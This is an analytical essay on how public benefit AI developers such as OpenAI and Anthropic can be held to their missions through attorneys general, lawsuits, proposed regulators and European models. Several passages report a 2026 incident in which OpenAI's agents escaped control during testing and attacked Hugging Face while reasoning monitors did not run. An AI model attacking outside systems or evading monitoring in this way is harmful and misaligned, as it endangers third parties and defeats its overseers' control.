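The committee's resources are harder to defend. Its members are part-time directors with no visible staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is a worrying way for the nonprofit's chair to talk about a body that is supposed to check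 the PBC's work, though it is a reasonable description of who does the research.

The agreements require the PBC to give the nonprofit the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI therefore cannot easily blame the agreements if the committee has no staff of its own. The nonprofit would have either not asked for staff or not enforced its rights, and an attorney general could press it on this.

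The committee's oversight faced its hardest challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitors meant to read the models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. Because OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee failed or the PBC kept it uninformed.

Not For Private Gain's review of 20 commitments, completed just before Christiano's appointment, shows how little outsiders can verify. The coalition rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, usually because there was no sign of a breach. It had doubts about another five. The last two, on the second nonprofit director and the annual report, were not yet due. The coalition did not declare any commitment plainly broken, even though a campaign group has every reason to look for breaches. But many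 of the commitments concern private contracts and meetings, where a breach could go unnoticed.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California was already investigating OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident became a public controversy. Aguilar and Bracy reported on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, that Bonta's office, replying to their public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation. They did not report what the investigation was about.

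The California Attorney General's Office later opened a formal investigation into the incident itself. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC in a San Francisco court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

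OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General cites this in the complaint as evidence of poor monitoring, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If the state proves this, it will also raise doubts about how the PBC's directors applied the mission-only rule, since the design of such tests is surely a safety and security issue.

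However, the front page of the complaint cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. A public nuisance is a harm to the community at large, such as pollution of a river. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's past as a charity, and together they offer remedies that the memorandum lacks, including civil penalties and orders that bind the PBC directly.

This makes the suit a poor test of the OpenAI agreements. A win for Bonta would show that a state can punish an AI developer for endangering the public, but not necessarily that it can make directors follow a mission. Information from the investigation could still help with the agreements, because Bonta could use it to question the nonprofit about what its committee did.

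### Musk's attempt to sue privately

Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose without either state's involvement. As a co-founder and early donor to the nonprofit, he argued that its leaders had betrayed the purpose he had given money for. Such suits are difficult because charity law generally leaves enforcing a charity's purpose to the attorney general, so that donors can't take a charity to court whenever they dislike its decisions.

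California's attorney general can allow a private person, known as a relator, to sue on the public's behalf. Musk applied for this status, but the attorney general refused, so Musk had to rely on his own dealings with OpenAI instead of representing its beneficiaries. OpenAI notified the federal court of the refusal in April 2025 in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

Whatever the reasons for the refusal, Musk would have had a conflict of interest in representing humanity against OpenAI. He was behind xAI, a competing developer, and would have gained commercially from anything that slowed OpenAI down. A rival can still have a good legal argument, and sometimes only a rival can afford to make it. But unless the attorney general had kept close control of the case, the public could not have stopped Musk from settling it on terms that suited xAI.

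Jennings instead used the case to alert the judge that Delaware was already reviewing the restructuring. She disclosed the review in a friend-of-the-court brief, as described in Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

Musk's case reached a jury in May 2026. It concerned what OpenAI's founders had promised in its early years, so the jury did not have to decide whether the company had kept its 2025 commitments to the states. The memorandum also preserves both parties' rights in other litigation. The trial's main value for enforcing the 2025 commitments was the testimony it produced.

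### Where the states' leverage came from

The OpenAI agreements show that public officials can negotiate detailed conditions for a PBC. Their rule for safety decisions is stricter than anything in Delaware's statute, and a committee with the power to stop a release is more useful than a general duty to consider the public. OpenAI has raised very large sums since accepting these terms, which is good evidence that they do not deter investors.

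The attorneys general could insist on these terms only because OpenAI wanted to restructure a charity. During their review, either could have gone to court to block the plan, and investors would have hesitated to fund a structure that a judge might reject. Most of that leverage disappeared when the restructuring closed. If Bonta now wanted a clear definition of safety and security issues, or a full-time staff for the committee, OpenAI could refuse, and Bonta would have to prove that existing law or the memorandum already required it.

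OpenAI's planned stock market listing may restore some of this leverage. If the listing required changes to the nonprofit's Class N rights, OpenAI would have to notify the states, and it would have strong reason to avoid a public dispute with an attorney general just before selling shares. A listing that didn't change those rights would not give the states the same opportunity.

Anthropic has never been a charity, so neither state had charitable assets to protect when it became a PBC or when it listed on Nasdaq. Like OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors and has no duty to make investors richer, but Anthropic designed the trust itself, without having to negotiate its terms with an attorney general. California could sue Anthropic for misleading or endangering the public, as it has sued OpenAI, but the state has no memorandum to enforce if Anthropic's directors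 put revenue ahead of safety.

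## Should attorneys general have power over every benefit corporation?

No charity controls Anthropic, so if its directors quietly gave up on the mission and ran the company for revenue alone, an attorney general could only try to dissolve the company, sue it for deceiving the public or demand its records. As Not For Private Gain (2025) warned during the OpenAI review, attorneys general have no direct authority over a PBC board's decision to put profit before purpose unless the board commits a crime.

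### Dissolving the company

The most drastic power of Delaware's attorney general is to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers, privileges or franchises (section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, 2026). The court can then appoint trustees or receivers to wind the company up.

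Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, could argue that a PBC misuses a privilege if its directors enjoy the form's generous legal protection but ignore the mission that justifies it. The argument is untested, and past cases are discouraging. OpenCasebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes revocation as a rare remedy for organisations whose crimes are severe and continual. In 2018 the Court of Chancery cancelled the founding certificates of the companies behind Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. Even then, according to the casebook, the court relied on a similar provision for limited liability companies, not on section 284.

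A judge would be unlikely to treat a company that neglected its mission but broke no law like one that had broken the law. The judge would also have good reason to fear dissolving the company. Trustees winding up Anthropic, for example, would have to find a new owner for its models, and the highest bidder might be less careful than Anthropic had been. The 2005 text of *Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 3-513* let judges direct a company to remedy the problem instead. Delaware could copy that, but it would still have to say whether neglecting a mission counts as misuse.

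### Suing over deceptive claims

Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. Attorneys general can use these statutes to seek injunctions and compensation for consumers, as Hacker (2016) explains in *"Profit, People, Planet" Perverted*, a law review note on benefit corporations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar federal law.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Axios reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony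 from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The list of documents suggests that investigators in a deception case would compare what a company told its customers with its own records. If Anthropic had advertised that it tested every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its records showed that it had skipped one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. But a deception case would fail against a board that tested every model, found alarming results and went ahead anyway, provided the company had never promised otherwise. The FTC can also challenge unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury, but that rule applies equally to conventional companies such as Google. Neither kind of case depends on what directors owe to a mission.

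California's suit against OpenAI has the same limits. The state alleges that OpenAI had privately acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A court can check those numbers against what OpenAI told the public. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) also quotes Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, blaming an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. That closely resembles a complaint about balancing, but Bonta has not brought a balancing claim, and section 367 would bar one because California does not own enough of OpenAI.

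Bonta could try to get round this by using the California statute, which bans "unlawful" business practices as well as deceptive ones. The state's courts generally let plaintiffs base such claims on violations of other laws, so he could argue that a failure to balance is unlawful. The company would reply that Delaware law governs its directors' duties and reserves this claim for stockholders, and it would probably win.

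The possible penalties are hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC would together owe $400,000 in penalties. If it counted one for each of a million Californians who read a misleading promise, they would owe $5 billion.

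One advantage of deception law over the balancing requirement is that it can reach executives personally. Florida's Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law and wants the court to hold Sam Altman liable as well. An exculpation clause would not protect Altman from that claim, because such clauses cover only liability to the company and its stockholders.

### Demanding records

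At a conference on 30 September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic and called this a top priority (Cheng 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). His office served its subpoena on OpenAI the same day and sued the company less than seven weeks later. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that also wants answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

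An attorney general can generally investigate only possible breaches of laws the office enforces. Bonta therefore could not subpoena Anthropic's board minutes just to see how the directors balance safety and revenue. But he might well ask for the same minutes if he were checking one of the company's public claims about safety. Anything he quoted from them in a complaint could give a stockholder the credible basis for a section 220 demand. At present, this indirect help may be the most an attorney general can do to enforce the balancing requirement.

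### Who has proposed a wider power

Law professors were arguing for public enforcement of directors' duties well before any AI developer became a PBC. In *Toward a Public Enforcement Model for Directors' Duty of Oversight*, Jones and Welsh (2012) argued for it at ordinary corporations, complaining that Delaware judges praise careful oversight but hold directors liable only for intentional violations of their duties. In *Regulating Social Enterprise* (2014), Dana Brakman Reiser considered what attorneys general might do about benefit corporations, and Mark Loewenstein and Mitch Nass also suggested a role for government.

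Hacker set out the idea most fully. Attorneys general would approve each benefit corporation before it formed and receive its report every year. They would also have powers like those of Britain's regulator of community interest companies, who can inspect a company's books, sue it and remove its directors.

Hacker worried mainly about shams, companies that become benefit corporations to win customers who will pay more for ethical goods. Prior approval might catch some of those, but it would do little about Anthropic or OpenAI, which would surely have passed. The worry with an AI developer is that a sincere company will change under commercial pressure years after its approval.

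State legislatures have mostly avoided giving attorneys general this power. Hawaii's statute says that enforcement comes from transparency and accountability provisions, "not from governmental oversight". The closest thing to an exception is an Illinois law on low-profit limited liability companies, which are a different kind of business. It treats the people who run these companies as trustees of charitable assets, so the attorney general can supervise them. Hacker doubts that this would work for benefit corporations, because a company could avoid supervision by setting nothing aside for charity. At Anthropic, such supervision might cover the shares pledged to the Public Benefit Fund, but not a decision to release a model.

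### What a statute would have to settle

Delaware could exempt its attorney general from the ownership threshold by adding a sentence to section 367. The rest of the design is harder.

Jennings's office is the obvious choice to hold the power, because Delaware law creates the duty. But most of the people affected live elsewhere, and the OpenAI review probably achieved more because California took part. Delaware could give the same power to the attorney general of the state where a PBC has its headquarters. Requiring both officials to sue in the Court of Chancery would prevent conflicting orders.

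The statute would also have to specify what justifies a case. Charity law lets an attorney general act on fairly general suspicion, which would be alarming for a business that makes hundreds of contestable decisions a year. A narrower rule could allow a case only after a missing benefit report, a serious safety incident or a pattern of conflicts between mission and revenue that the board always resolved in favour of revenue. Officials could spot such a pattern only if companies had to report these conflicts, and currently they don't have to.

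How strictly a judge reviews the directors' decision matters more than either of these choices. One possible model is the proposal in *Splitting Caremark* (Bubb, 2026) to divide directors' duty of oversight into a duty to protect the business and a duty to keep the company within the law. Under the second duty, judges would review inattention to monitoring for gross negligence and treat knowingly helping the company to break the law as bad faith. That duty would not cover a lawful but reckless release. A legislature could adapt the model by requiring directors to monitor the mission too, but gross negligence would still be a lenient test. The stricter alternative is the reasonableness standard that Vice Chancellor Cook discussed but did not adopt in *Drakes Landing*.

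Of the possible remedies, access to records costs little and would probably do the most good, since it helps everyone else who might hold the board to account. An injunction could make directors reconsider a decision with the right information. Removing a director makes sense only in cases of dishonesty, because whoever elected that director would usually choose the replacement. Fines and the loss of PBC status have the same drawbacks here as they do for a missing benefit report.

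### The same case with and without the safe harbour

If Delaware gave its attorney general standing and changed nothing else, the attorney general could sue the board in the earlier example, which released a model after its safety team had warned in writing that the model helped with cyberattacks. The attorney general could subpoena emails that a stockholder can now rarely get, and would not have to worry about the share price. But section 365(b) would still protect directors who were informed and disinterested. *A Strong First Step* (2025), a law review article on PBCs, makes the general point that suits over balancing meet the same deference that hinders suits over profit. Judges would have no reason to defer less because a public official had brought the case.

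The legislature could also lift the safe harbour in cases brought by the attorney general and tell judges to decide whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. The likely results would then depend on what the board had done.

| What the board did | Stockholder suing today | Attorney general, safe harbour kept | Attorney general, reasonableness review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted without reading the memo | Could win, if anyone sues | Could win | Very likely wins |
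| Read the memo but discussed only revenue | Probably loses | Probably loses | Probably wins an order to reconsider |
| Read the memo and weighed the danger seriously | Loses | Loses | Probably loses |

Giving attorneys general standing to sue, without also adopting the stricter standard, would therefore help in the worst cases, where directors have no defence but no stockholder has a reason to sue. Those cases are probably rare at companies with good lawyers. A board seems much more likely to go through the papers and then discuss only money, and the attorney general could act on that only under the stricter standard. When directors have weighed the danger seriously, the state should usually lose, because a judge is unlikely to know better than they do.

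Neither version would let the state act before a release unless the company had to give it notice.

### How far the comparison with charities goes

Supporters of the proposal rely heavily on charity law. Attorneys general already represent the beneficiaries of charities, and the people an AI developer promises to benefit are just as hard to bring together in a lawsuit. Jones and Welsh called power over the directors of for-profit companies a "natural extension" of what attorneys general already do.

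The comparison with charities is weaker when it comes to money. A charity has permanently dedicated its assets to a cause, usually in return for tax exemption, and has no owners to object if someone misuses them. A benefit corporation pays ordinary taxes, and its investors supplied the money in the hope of a return, so the state has less of a claim to supervise how directors use that money.

Judges would not necessarily be stricter under charity law, either. Hacker concedes that courts tend to defer to nonprofit directors much as they defer to company directors. In 1986 New York's highest court held that a nonprofit's directors had authority to define its mission and were not bound by the wording of its founding documents.

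Attorneys general also have limited experience making the kind of judgments this power would require. Their successes with charities mostly involve fraudulent fundraising, self-dealing and organisations that need restructuring. Oregon's attorney general, for example, publishes a list of the charities that spend the smallest share of donations on their causes. This work is useful, but it requires accounting skills more than expertise in AI.

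A large attorney general's office can manage one investigation the length of California's review of OpenAI, but it could not supervise every benefit corporation nearly as carefully. The Grunin Center counted more than 3,000 in Colorado alone, and Hacker's system of prior approval would add a review of each new one. Officials who spent their time on thousands of bakeries and clothing firms would have less time for the companies that could do the most harm. The power would be more useful if it covered only PBCs above a certain size, or those whose products could cause mass harm.

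### Objections to the power

One objection is that the duty is too vague for a public official to enforce. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that OpenAI's diffuse mission and its newly legitimate profit motive leave no benchmark for testing how directors balance the two. If that is right, an attorney general could challenge almost any decision, and nobody could predict the outcome. The best reply is to limit the attorney general to reviewing the directors' process and the company's own commitments. A judge can decide whether directors read a warning, or whether the company ran the tests it had publicly promised, without knowing what benefits humanity. Under this limit, the state could do nothing about a board that followed a careful process but made a terrible decision.

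**Politicians would misuse this power.** Most state attorneys general are elected, and many go on to run for higher office. In the dispute over the Department of War's contract, one attorney general could have used a vague duty to sue Anthropic for refusing to help defend the country while another used it to sue OpenAI for agreeing to, and both could have claimed to be acting for humanity.

Suspicion of political motives is less of a problem when the rules are clear. In October 2016, a month before the presidential election, New York's attorney general ordered Donald Trump's foundation to stop raising money in the state. Critics could question the motive, but anyone could check that the foundation had failed to register properly. Compliance with the balancing requirement is harder to check.

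Companies would also try to use this power against their competitors. In April 2026 OpenAI asked Bonta to investigate Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whom it accused of colluding against it, according to ArcaMax. An inquiry can also hurt a company before anyone has proved wrongdoing. The FTC sent its demand for testimony on the day Anthropic was pitching its share sale to investors. The timing may well have been a coincidence, but an ambitious official could choose such a day on purpose.

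The record so far is mildly reassuring about party politics, because attorneys general from both parties have sued OpenAI. Florida's James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued in June 2026 in what he called the first state-led case of its kind (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Bonta, a Democrat, followed in November. This could mean that both saw a real problem, or that suing OpenAI is popular. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A statute could require the state to get a judge's permission before filing a balancing case. That would stop the weakest cases, but attorneys general could still publicise their accusations.

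Most lawyers who work for attorneys general do not understand AI, but their offices bring cases about medicines and pollution with the help of hired experts. Speed is a bigger difficulty, because an office that starts looking for experts when a complaint arrives will struggle to act before a release. A specialist agency could keep technical staff permanently, though Hacker thinks attorneys general would be less open to collusion with the companies than a separate commission.

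**Delaware would probably not pass such a law.** The state earns a large part of its revenue from taxes and fees on companies incorporated there, most of which have little other connection with it. Those companies can leave, as Tesla did in 2024 when it moved to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package. Delaware's legislature made it harder for stockholders to get records in 2025, so it seems unlikely to let another public official sue companies soon afterwards.

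If the power covered only the largest PBCs, Delaware would lose little revenue directly from their leaving, because it caps the annual tax that any one company pays. Delaware would be more afraid that ordinary corporations would expect the power to be extended to them. It could answer that such corporations have made no promise to the public and would face no new duty. A PBC could also escape the power without leaving the state, by amending its charter to become an ordinary corporation. The statute would therefore have to preserve the attorney general's power over decisions the board made before the change.

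## Would a dedicated regulator do better?

A specialist agency could employ its own AI experts and check all year whether a company is following its mission, which an attorney general with thousands of other organisations to watch cannot do. Britain set up an agency of this kind in 2005 for small companies that serve their communities. In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a Californian, proposed one for AI developers.

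### California's proposed commission

Oldham's initiative would have created a California Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission, with seven appointed members, inside the state's Department of Justice. According to the California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026), the official summary for voters, covered companies would have had to demonstrate their public benefit, assist workers displaced by AI, mitigate the risks of their systems, and get the commission's approval before "substantially expanding" what those systems could do.

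The commission's main tool would have been a public benefit plan, in which each company explained how it meant to keep its promises to the public, keep its AI safe and under human oversight, and avoid concentrating power. The commission would have approved the plan or sent it back. It would also have held an annual competition for members of the public to propose better ways to meet these aims, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), a review by the state's fiscal adviser. It could have audited companies, overseen some of their governance and large transactions, and issued emergency orders. CalMatters (2026) reported that it could also have shut down AI models.

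Delaware's section 366 lets a PBC choose its own goals and assess its own progress, so this would have been a big change. Anthropic would have needed approval for something like its five pillars. The commissioners could have insisted on goals that depended on Anthropic's own conduct, but also on goals that suited their politics. Approval of the pillar about democracies leading in AI, for example, might have depended on who the commissioners were.

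The power to approve new capabilities matters most, because the commission could have used it before a release. If it had seen the safety team's memo warning that a new model helped with cyberattacks, it could have withheld approval until the developer fixed the problem. It would not have needed to own shares or prove that the directors were grossly negligent. How well the power worked would have depended on what counted as a substantial expansion. The commission would have had a few large decisions a year if the phrase covered only new generations of models, but companies would have spent much of the year waiting for answers if it covered every significant update.

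Fines would have started at 5% of a company's annual gross revenue for a first violation and risen to as much as 100% if the company left a violation uncorrected for long enough. Executives who knowingly broke the rules could have owed $10 million per violation. Expanding a model's capabilities without permission, or obstructing an investigation, could have been a felony with up to five years in prison. A "broad group of individuals" could also have sued for damages.

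The highest fines were probably too high to be useful. A fine equal to a year's revenue could bankrupt a developer that spends most of what it earns, destroying the company whose mission the commission was trying to protect. Companies might reasonably have expected the commission never to impose one. The personal fines were a more believable threat, although $10 million is not much to a founder with billions in stock.

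The commission would have funded itself by charging the companies 1% to 2% of their gross revenue in California. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, plus a start-up cost to the state of between millions and tens of millions. At the 1% rate, the companies would have needed a combined $3 billion of revenue in California for the charge to raise $30 million.

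### Would it have covered Anthropic and OpenAI?

The official summary limits the commission to companies "incorporated as 'public benefit corporations' or nonprofits under California law". Read literally, this excludes both developers and OpenAI's nonprofit, which are all incorporated in Delaware. The commission might therefore have had no leading AI developer to regulate.

Oldham can hardly have intended that. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes the test differently, as thresholds for spending on computing, "California nexus" and public benefit or nonprofit status. A nexus, or connection, might mean a headquarters or customers in the state, and both developers have a headquarters and many customers there. The office also expected the levy to cover most of the cost, which makes sense only if at least one company with very large sales in California had to pay it. The broader reading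 is more plausible, but any company facing a fine of 5% of its revenue would have gone to court over the words "under California law".

Clearer drafting would not have solved the whole problem, because Delaware law would still have governed how the two boards ran their companies. Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applies some of the state's own rules to certain out-of-state companies with most of their business and voting shares in California, but Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a Delaware company in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). A California commission would have had a stronger legal basis for controlling what companies did in the state, such as releasing models, than for telling their directors how to balance competing interests.

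On the same day, Oldham filed a second initiative that did not rely on a company's legal form. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* describes job losses and other harms from AI as costs that developers impose on everyone else, a description that applies to Google as much as to Anthropic. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that it would have set up a separate AI Safety Commission with the power to license AI companies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office expected that commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year as well. State legislators have also considered a more general body. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a bill, already passed by the state Senate by 31 votes to 7, for a commission on AI safety standards.

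### Why voters never decided

The state cleared initiative 25-0033 for signature gathering on 4 February 2026. Oldham then had until 3 August to collect 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Ballotpedia reports a 2024 average cost of $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, collecting the signatures would have cost about $8.2 million.

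Oldham had worked for his family's small boat-chartering business. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wrote the initiatives with help from chatbots and without lawyers, and that he said he never intended a serious campaign. OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother had also invested with an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI asked California's campaign finance watchdog to investigate. Oldham called the link to Anthropic "pure coincidence", and Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the initiatives and opposed them.

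Oldham withdrew initiative 25-0033 in late February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". Hackeling (2026) notified county officials on 26 February in the memo *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI suspected that a rival was behind the initiative. Nobody has shown this, but the suspicion points to a real difficulty. A rival would gain a great deal from a regulator that could delay a competitor's next model, and could use private lawsuits or the yearly competition to put pressure on that regulator.

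Poornima Ramarao, the mother of a former OpenAI employee who died in 2024, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity proposed another regulator. The California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026) describes a seven-member board to regulate nonprofit research organisations that had converted to for-profit status or moved charitable assets into a business. An earlier version would have let the board reverse conversions as far back as January 2024. The proposal suited OpenAI but would not have covered Anthropic, which was never a charity. It failed in August for lack of signatures, as Hackeling (2026) informed the counties in *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets*.

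Both failures are weak evidence about whether Californians want such a regulator. Oldham barely campaigned, and most groups without a rich backer cannot collect half a million signatures.

### The idea of a federal charter

A federal regulator would avoid the argument about which state's law applies. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed one in August 2018 in the Accountable Capitalism Act, before any large AI developer was a PBC. The bill would have required every American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a charter from a new Office of United States Corporations in the Department of Commerce.

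The bill's central duty, borrowed from benefit corporation laws, would have required directors to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Employees would have elected at least 40% of the board. At a state attorney general's request, the office could have revoked the charter of a company guilty of repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct.

The bill died without a Senate vote when that Congress ended in January 2019, and no version has become law since. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all now large enough that they would need a federal charter under the bill's revenue test. None of them could avoid the duty by leaving Delaware or giving up PBC status.

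But Warren's bill left it to shareholders, not the new office, to enforce that duty through lawsuits, and they would have had the same weak incentives to sue as they do in Delaware. The office could have acted only against companies that kept breaking the law, so a board that lawfully released a dangerous model would have had little reason to fear it.

### How Britain, Italy and France check a company's mission

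Three European countries already have someone other than shareholders check whether companies serve a stated purpose.

| Country and type of company | Who checks | Test | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, community interest company | A specialist regulator | Whether a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community | New directors, control of its property or a request to wind it up |
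| Italy, *società benefit* | The competition authority | Whether it pursues its stated benefit, under rules on misleading advertising and unfair practices | A fine, usually of up to €10 million |
| France, *société à mission* | An accredited outside body | Whether it meets the objectives in its articles | A court order to stop using the label |

Britain gives its regulator by far the strongest powers. Under a 2004 Act, the regulator can investigate a community interest company, remove its directors and appoint new ones, bring in a manager, and sue on the company's behalf. It can also transfer the company's property to an official who holds it in trust. The regulator may use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in such companies.

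In practice the regulator hardly uses its powers. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies (2025) reported 37,081 companies on the register in March 2025, 36 complaints over the year and no formal investigations. Preston (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier years in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, an opinion piece for a British charity magazine. In its 2022–23 report, the regulator called the lack of investigations "a fantastic achievement".

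Preston suspects that most people do not know the specialist regulator exists, which seems a better explanation for its few complaints than near-perfect conduct by the companies. The Fundraising Regulator, a separate British body that covers only fundraising, received 73 complaints about community interest companies in the year to August 2025, twice as many as their own regulator did. Still, the companies may simply behave well, as many are tiny, like Market Harborough Fixers, which teaches people to mend toasters and lamps. Their regulator may also settle some complaints informally.

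The office is also very small. Preston describes a part-time team of ten, including the regulator, whose main job is running Companies House, the national company register. The office spent £380,212 in 2024–25, or about £10 for each company, while the Charity Commission, which supervises charities in England and Wales, has about £223 for each charity. The regulator's office mostly handles paperwork. In 2024–25 it approved 8,376 new companies and took fees for 23,202 annual reports.

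Lack of money is only part of the explanation. In a year when the office formally investigated nobody, it collected £473,670 in fees, over £90,000 more than it spent. It may not have been free to spend the surplus. But it had promised "light touch regulation" from the start, as City AM's *What was the Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies?* notes. The British government now plans to merge it into Companies House.

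When Italy introduced benefit companies in 2016, it assigned enforcement to an existing agency. A company that does not pursue its stated benefit falls under the rules against misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices. This arguably goes further than American deception law, because the agency can start from the company's neglect of its mission without having to find a particular false advertisement.

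The same law required the authority to do this work with its existing resources. The authority has roughly 300 staff, who also handle mergers, cartels and consumer complaints, while Italy had more than 3,500 benefit companies by the end of 2023. It seems to have taken little or no action against these companies for neglecting their missions. The usual limit on its fines is €10 million, and Anthropic raised several thousand times that amount in its share sale. However, fines can reach 4% of turnover when a practice harms consumers in several EU countries.

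France relies on auditors. Since 2019 a French company has been able to write social and environmental objectives into its articles and call itself a *société à mission*. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors progress, and accredited outside auditors check it, usually every two years. The auditors can examine documents and visit the company, which must publish their opinion. If they find the company has missed an objective, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make it drop the label.

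That gives outsiders a right they lack in Delaware. The sanction is also better designed than Minnesota's, because a French company that loses the label still has the objectives in its articles. But losing the label is a mild punishment for a company whose customers don't care about it. Management also usually chooses the auditor. More than 1,000 companies had adopted the form by 2023, and court orders to drop the label seem to be very rare, if there have been any.

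The food group Danone is the best-known example. Its shareholders approved the form almost unanimously in June 2020. Nine months later, after pressure from activist investors, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the form. Danone kept its mission and its label. The auditors check objectives and have no say over who runs the company, so they could not have protected Faber even if they had thought removing him endangered the mission.

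### What would work for a trillion-dollar developer?

Britain's system depends on restrictions that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily accept. A community interest company can generally pay out no more than 35% of its available profits as dividends, and an "asset lock" keeps its property in use for the community. Its owners have little to gain from betraying the mission, so the regulator can supervise it lightly. Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI face no such limit on their gains. A regulator of either company would have to oversee a board under much stronger financial pressure than any the British regulator deals with.

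A regulator of the largest AI developers would have the advantage of overseeing few companies, currently two PBCs. If a specialist cost $500,000 a year including equipment and support, $30 million would pay for 60, or 30 for each company. Thirty people would be enough to read board papers, interview safety staff and follow a model through testing.

Recruiting those people would be harder than funding their salaries. The developers can offer far more money, and almost anyone with the right experience has worked for one of them, for a competitor or for an organisation they fund. The regulator could ease the shortage by accrediting outside evaluators, as France does, and choosing which of them examined each company. METR and Apollo Research already do this kind of evaluation. The developer would have to give the evaluators access and computing power.

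A dedicated regulator would need a workable test. Britain's community interest test would be useless for AI developers, because a reasonable person might easily think that Anthropic or OpenAI benefits the community, and would probably still think so after a reckless release. Auditing a company against its own objectives, as the French do, is more demanding, but only if the objectives are specific. California's benefit plan could have supplied specific objectives, because the commission would have had to approve a company's commitments before checking them.

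One such commitment might be that if the safety team gives the board a serious written warning about a model, the board will not release it until an outside evaluator has examined the danger. A regulator could check whether the board had kept this commitment without deciding what is good for humanity. The board in the earlier example would have broken it on the day it voted, and the regulator could have ordered the board to wait for the evaluator's report. If the report confirmed the danger, the directors could still release the model unless the regulator also had the power to refuse approval.

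That last power is the hardest to design. A commission that could refuse might prevent a disaster, but it might also take months over a harmless model, or give in because a governor wanted the company to stay in the state. A 30-day deadline for objections would reduce delay and let the company plan around it. If the regulator gave written reasons, the company could ask a court to review a refusal. But a company might withhold awkward test results until the thirtieth day, so the 30 days should start only when it has handed over all the material facts. California's memorandum with OpenAI already works this way for notice of a change of control.

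The British regulator's power to appoint directors keeps the people who elected a director from choosing a similar replacement. This power would be dangerous at an AI developer, because a government angry with Anthropic for refusing a military contract could install directors who would sign it. A regulator is more likely to use less drastic sanctions, such as ordering a board to reconsider a decision, fining executives who hide information, or delaying a release.

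The regulator would also need to be willing to use its powers. The British office describes its mission as ensuring effective regulation "to support the growth" of the companies it oversees, which gives it a reason to prefer finding nothing wrong. An AI regulator should not have the job of promoting the industry. It should also have to publish how many complaints it received, what it investigated and why it took no action, so that years of inactivity would at least be visible. Even then, a regulator funded by a levy on two companies would have some reason to keep them from closing or leaving the state.

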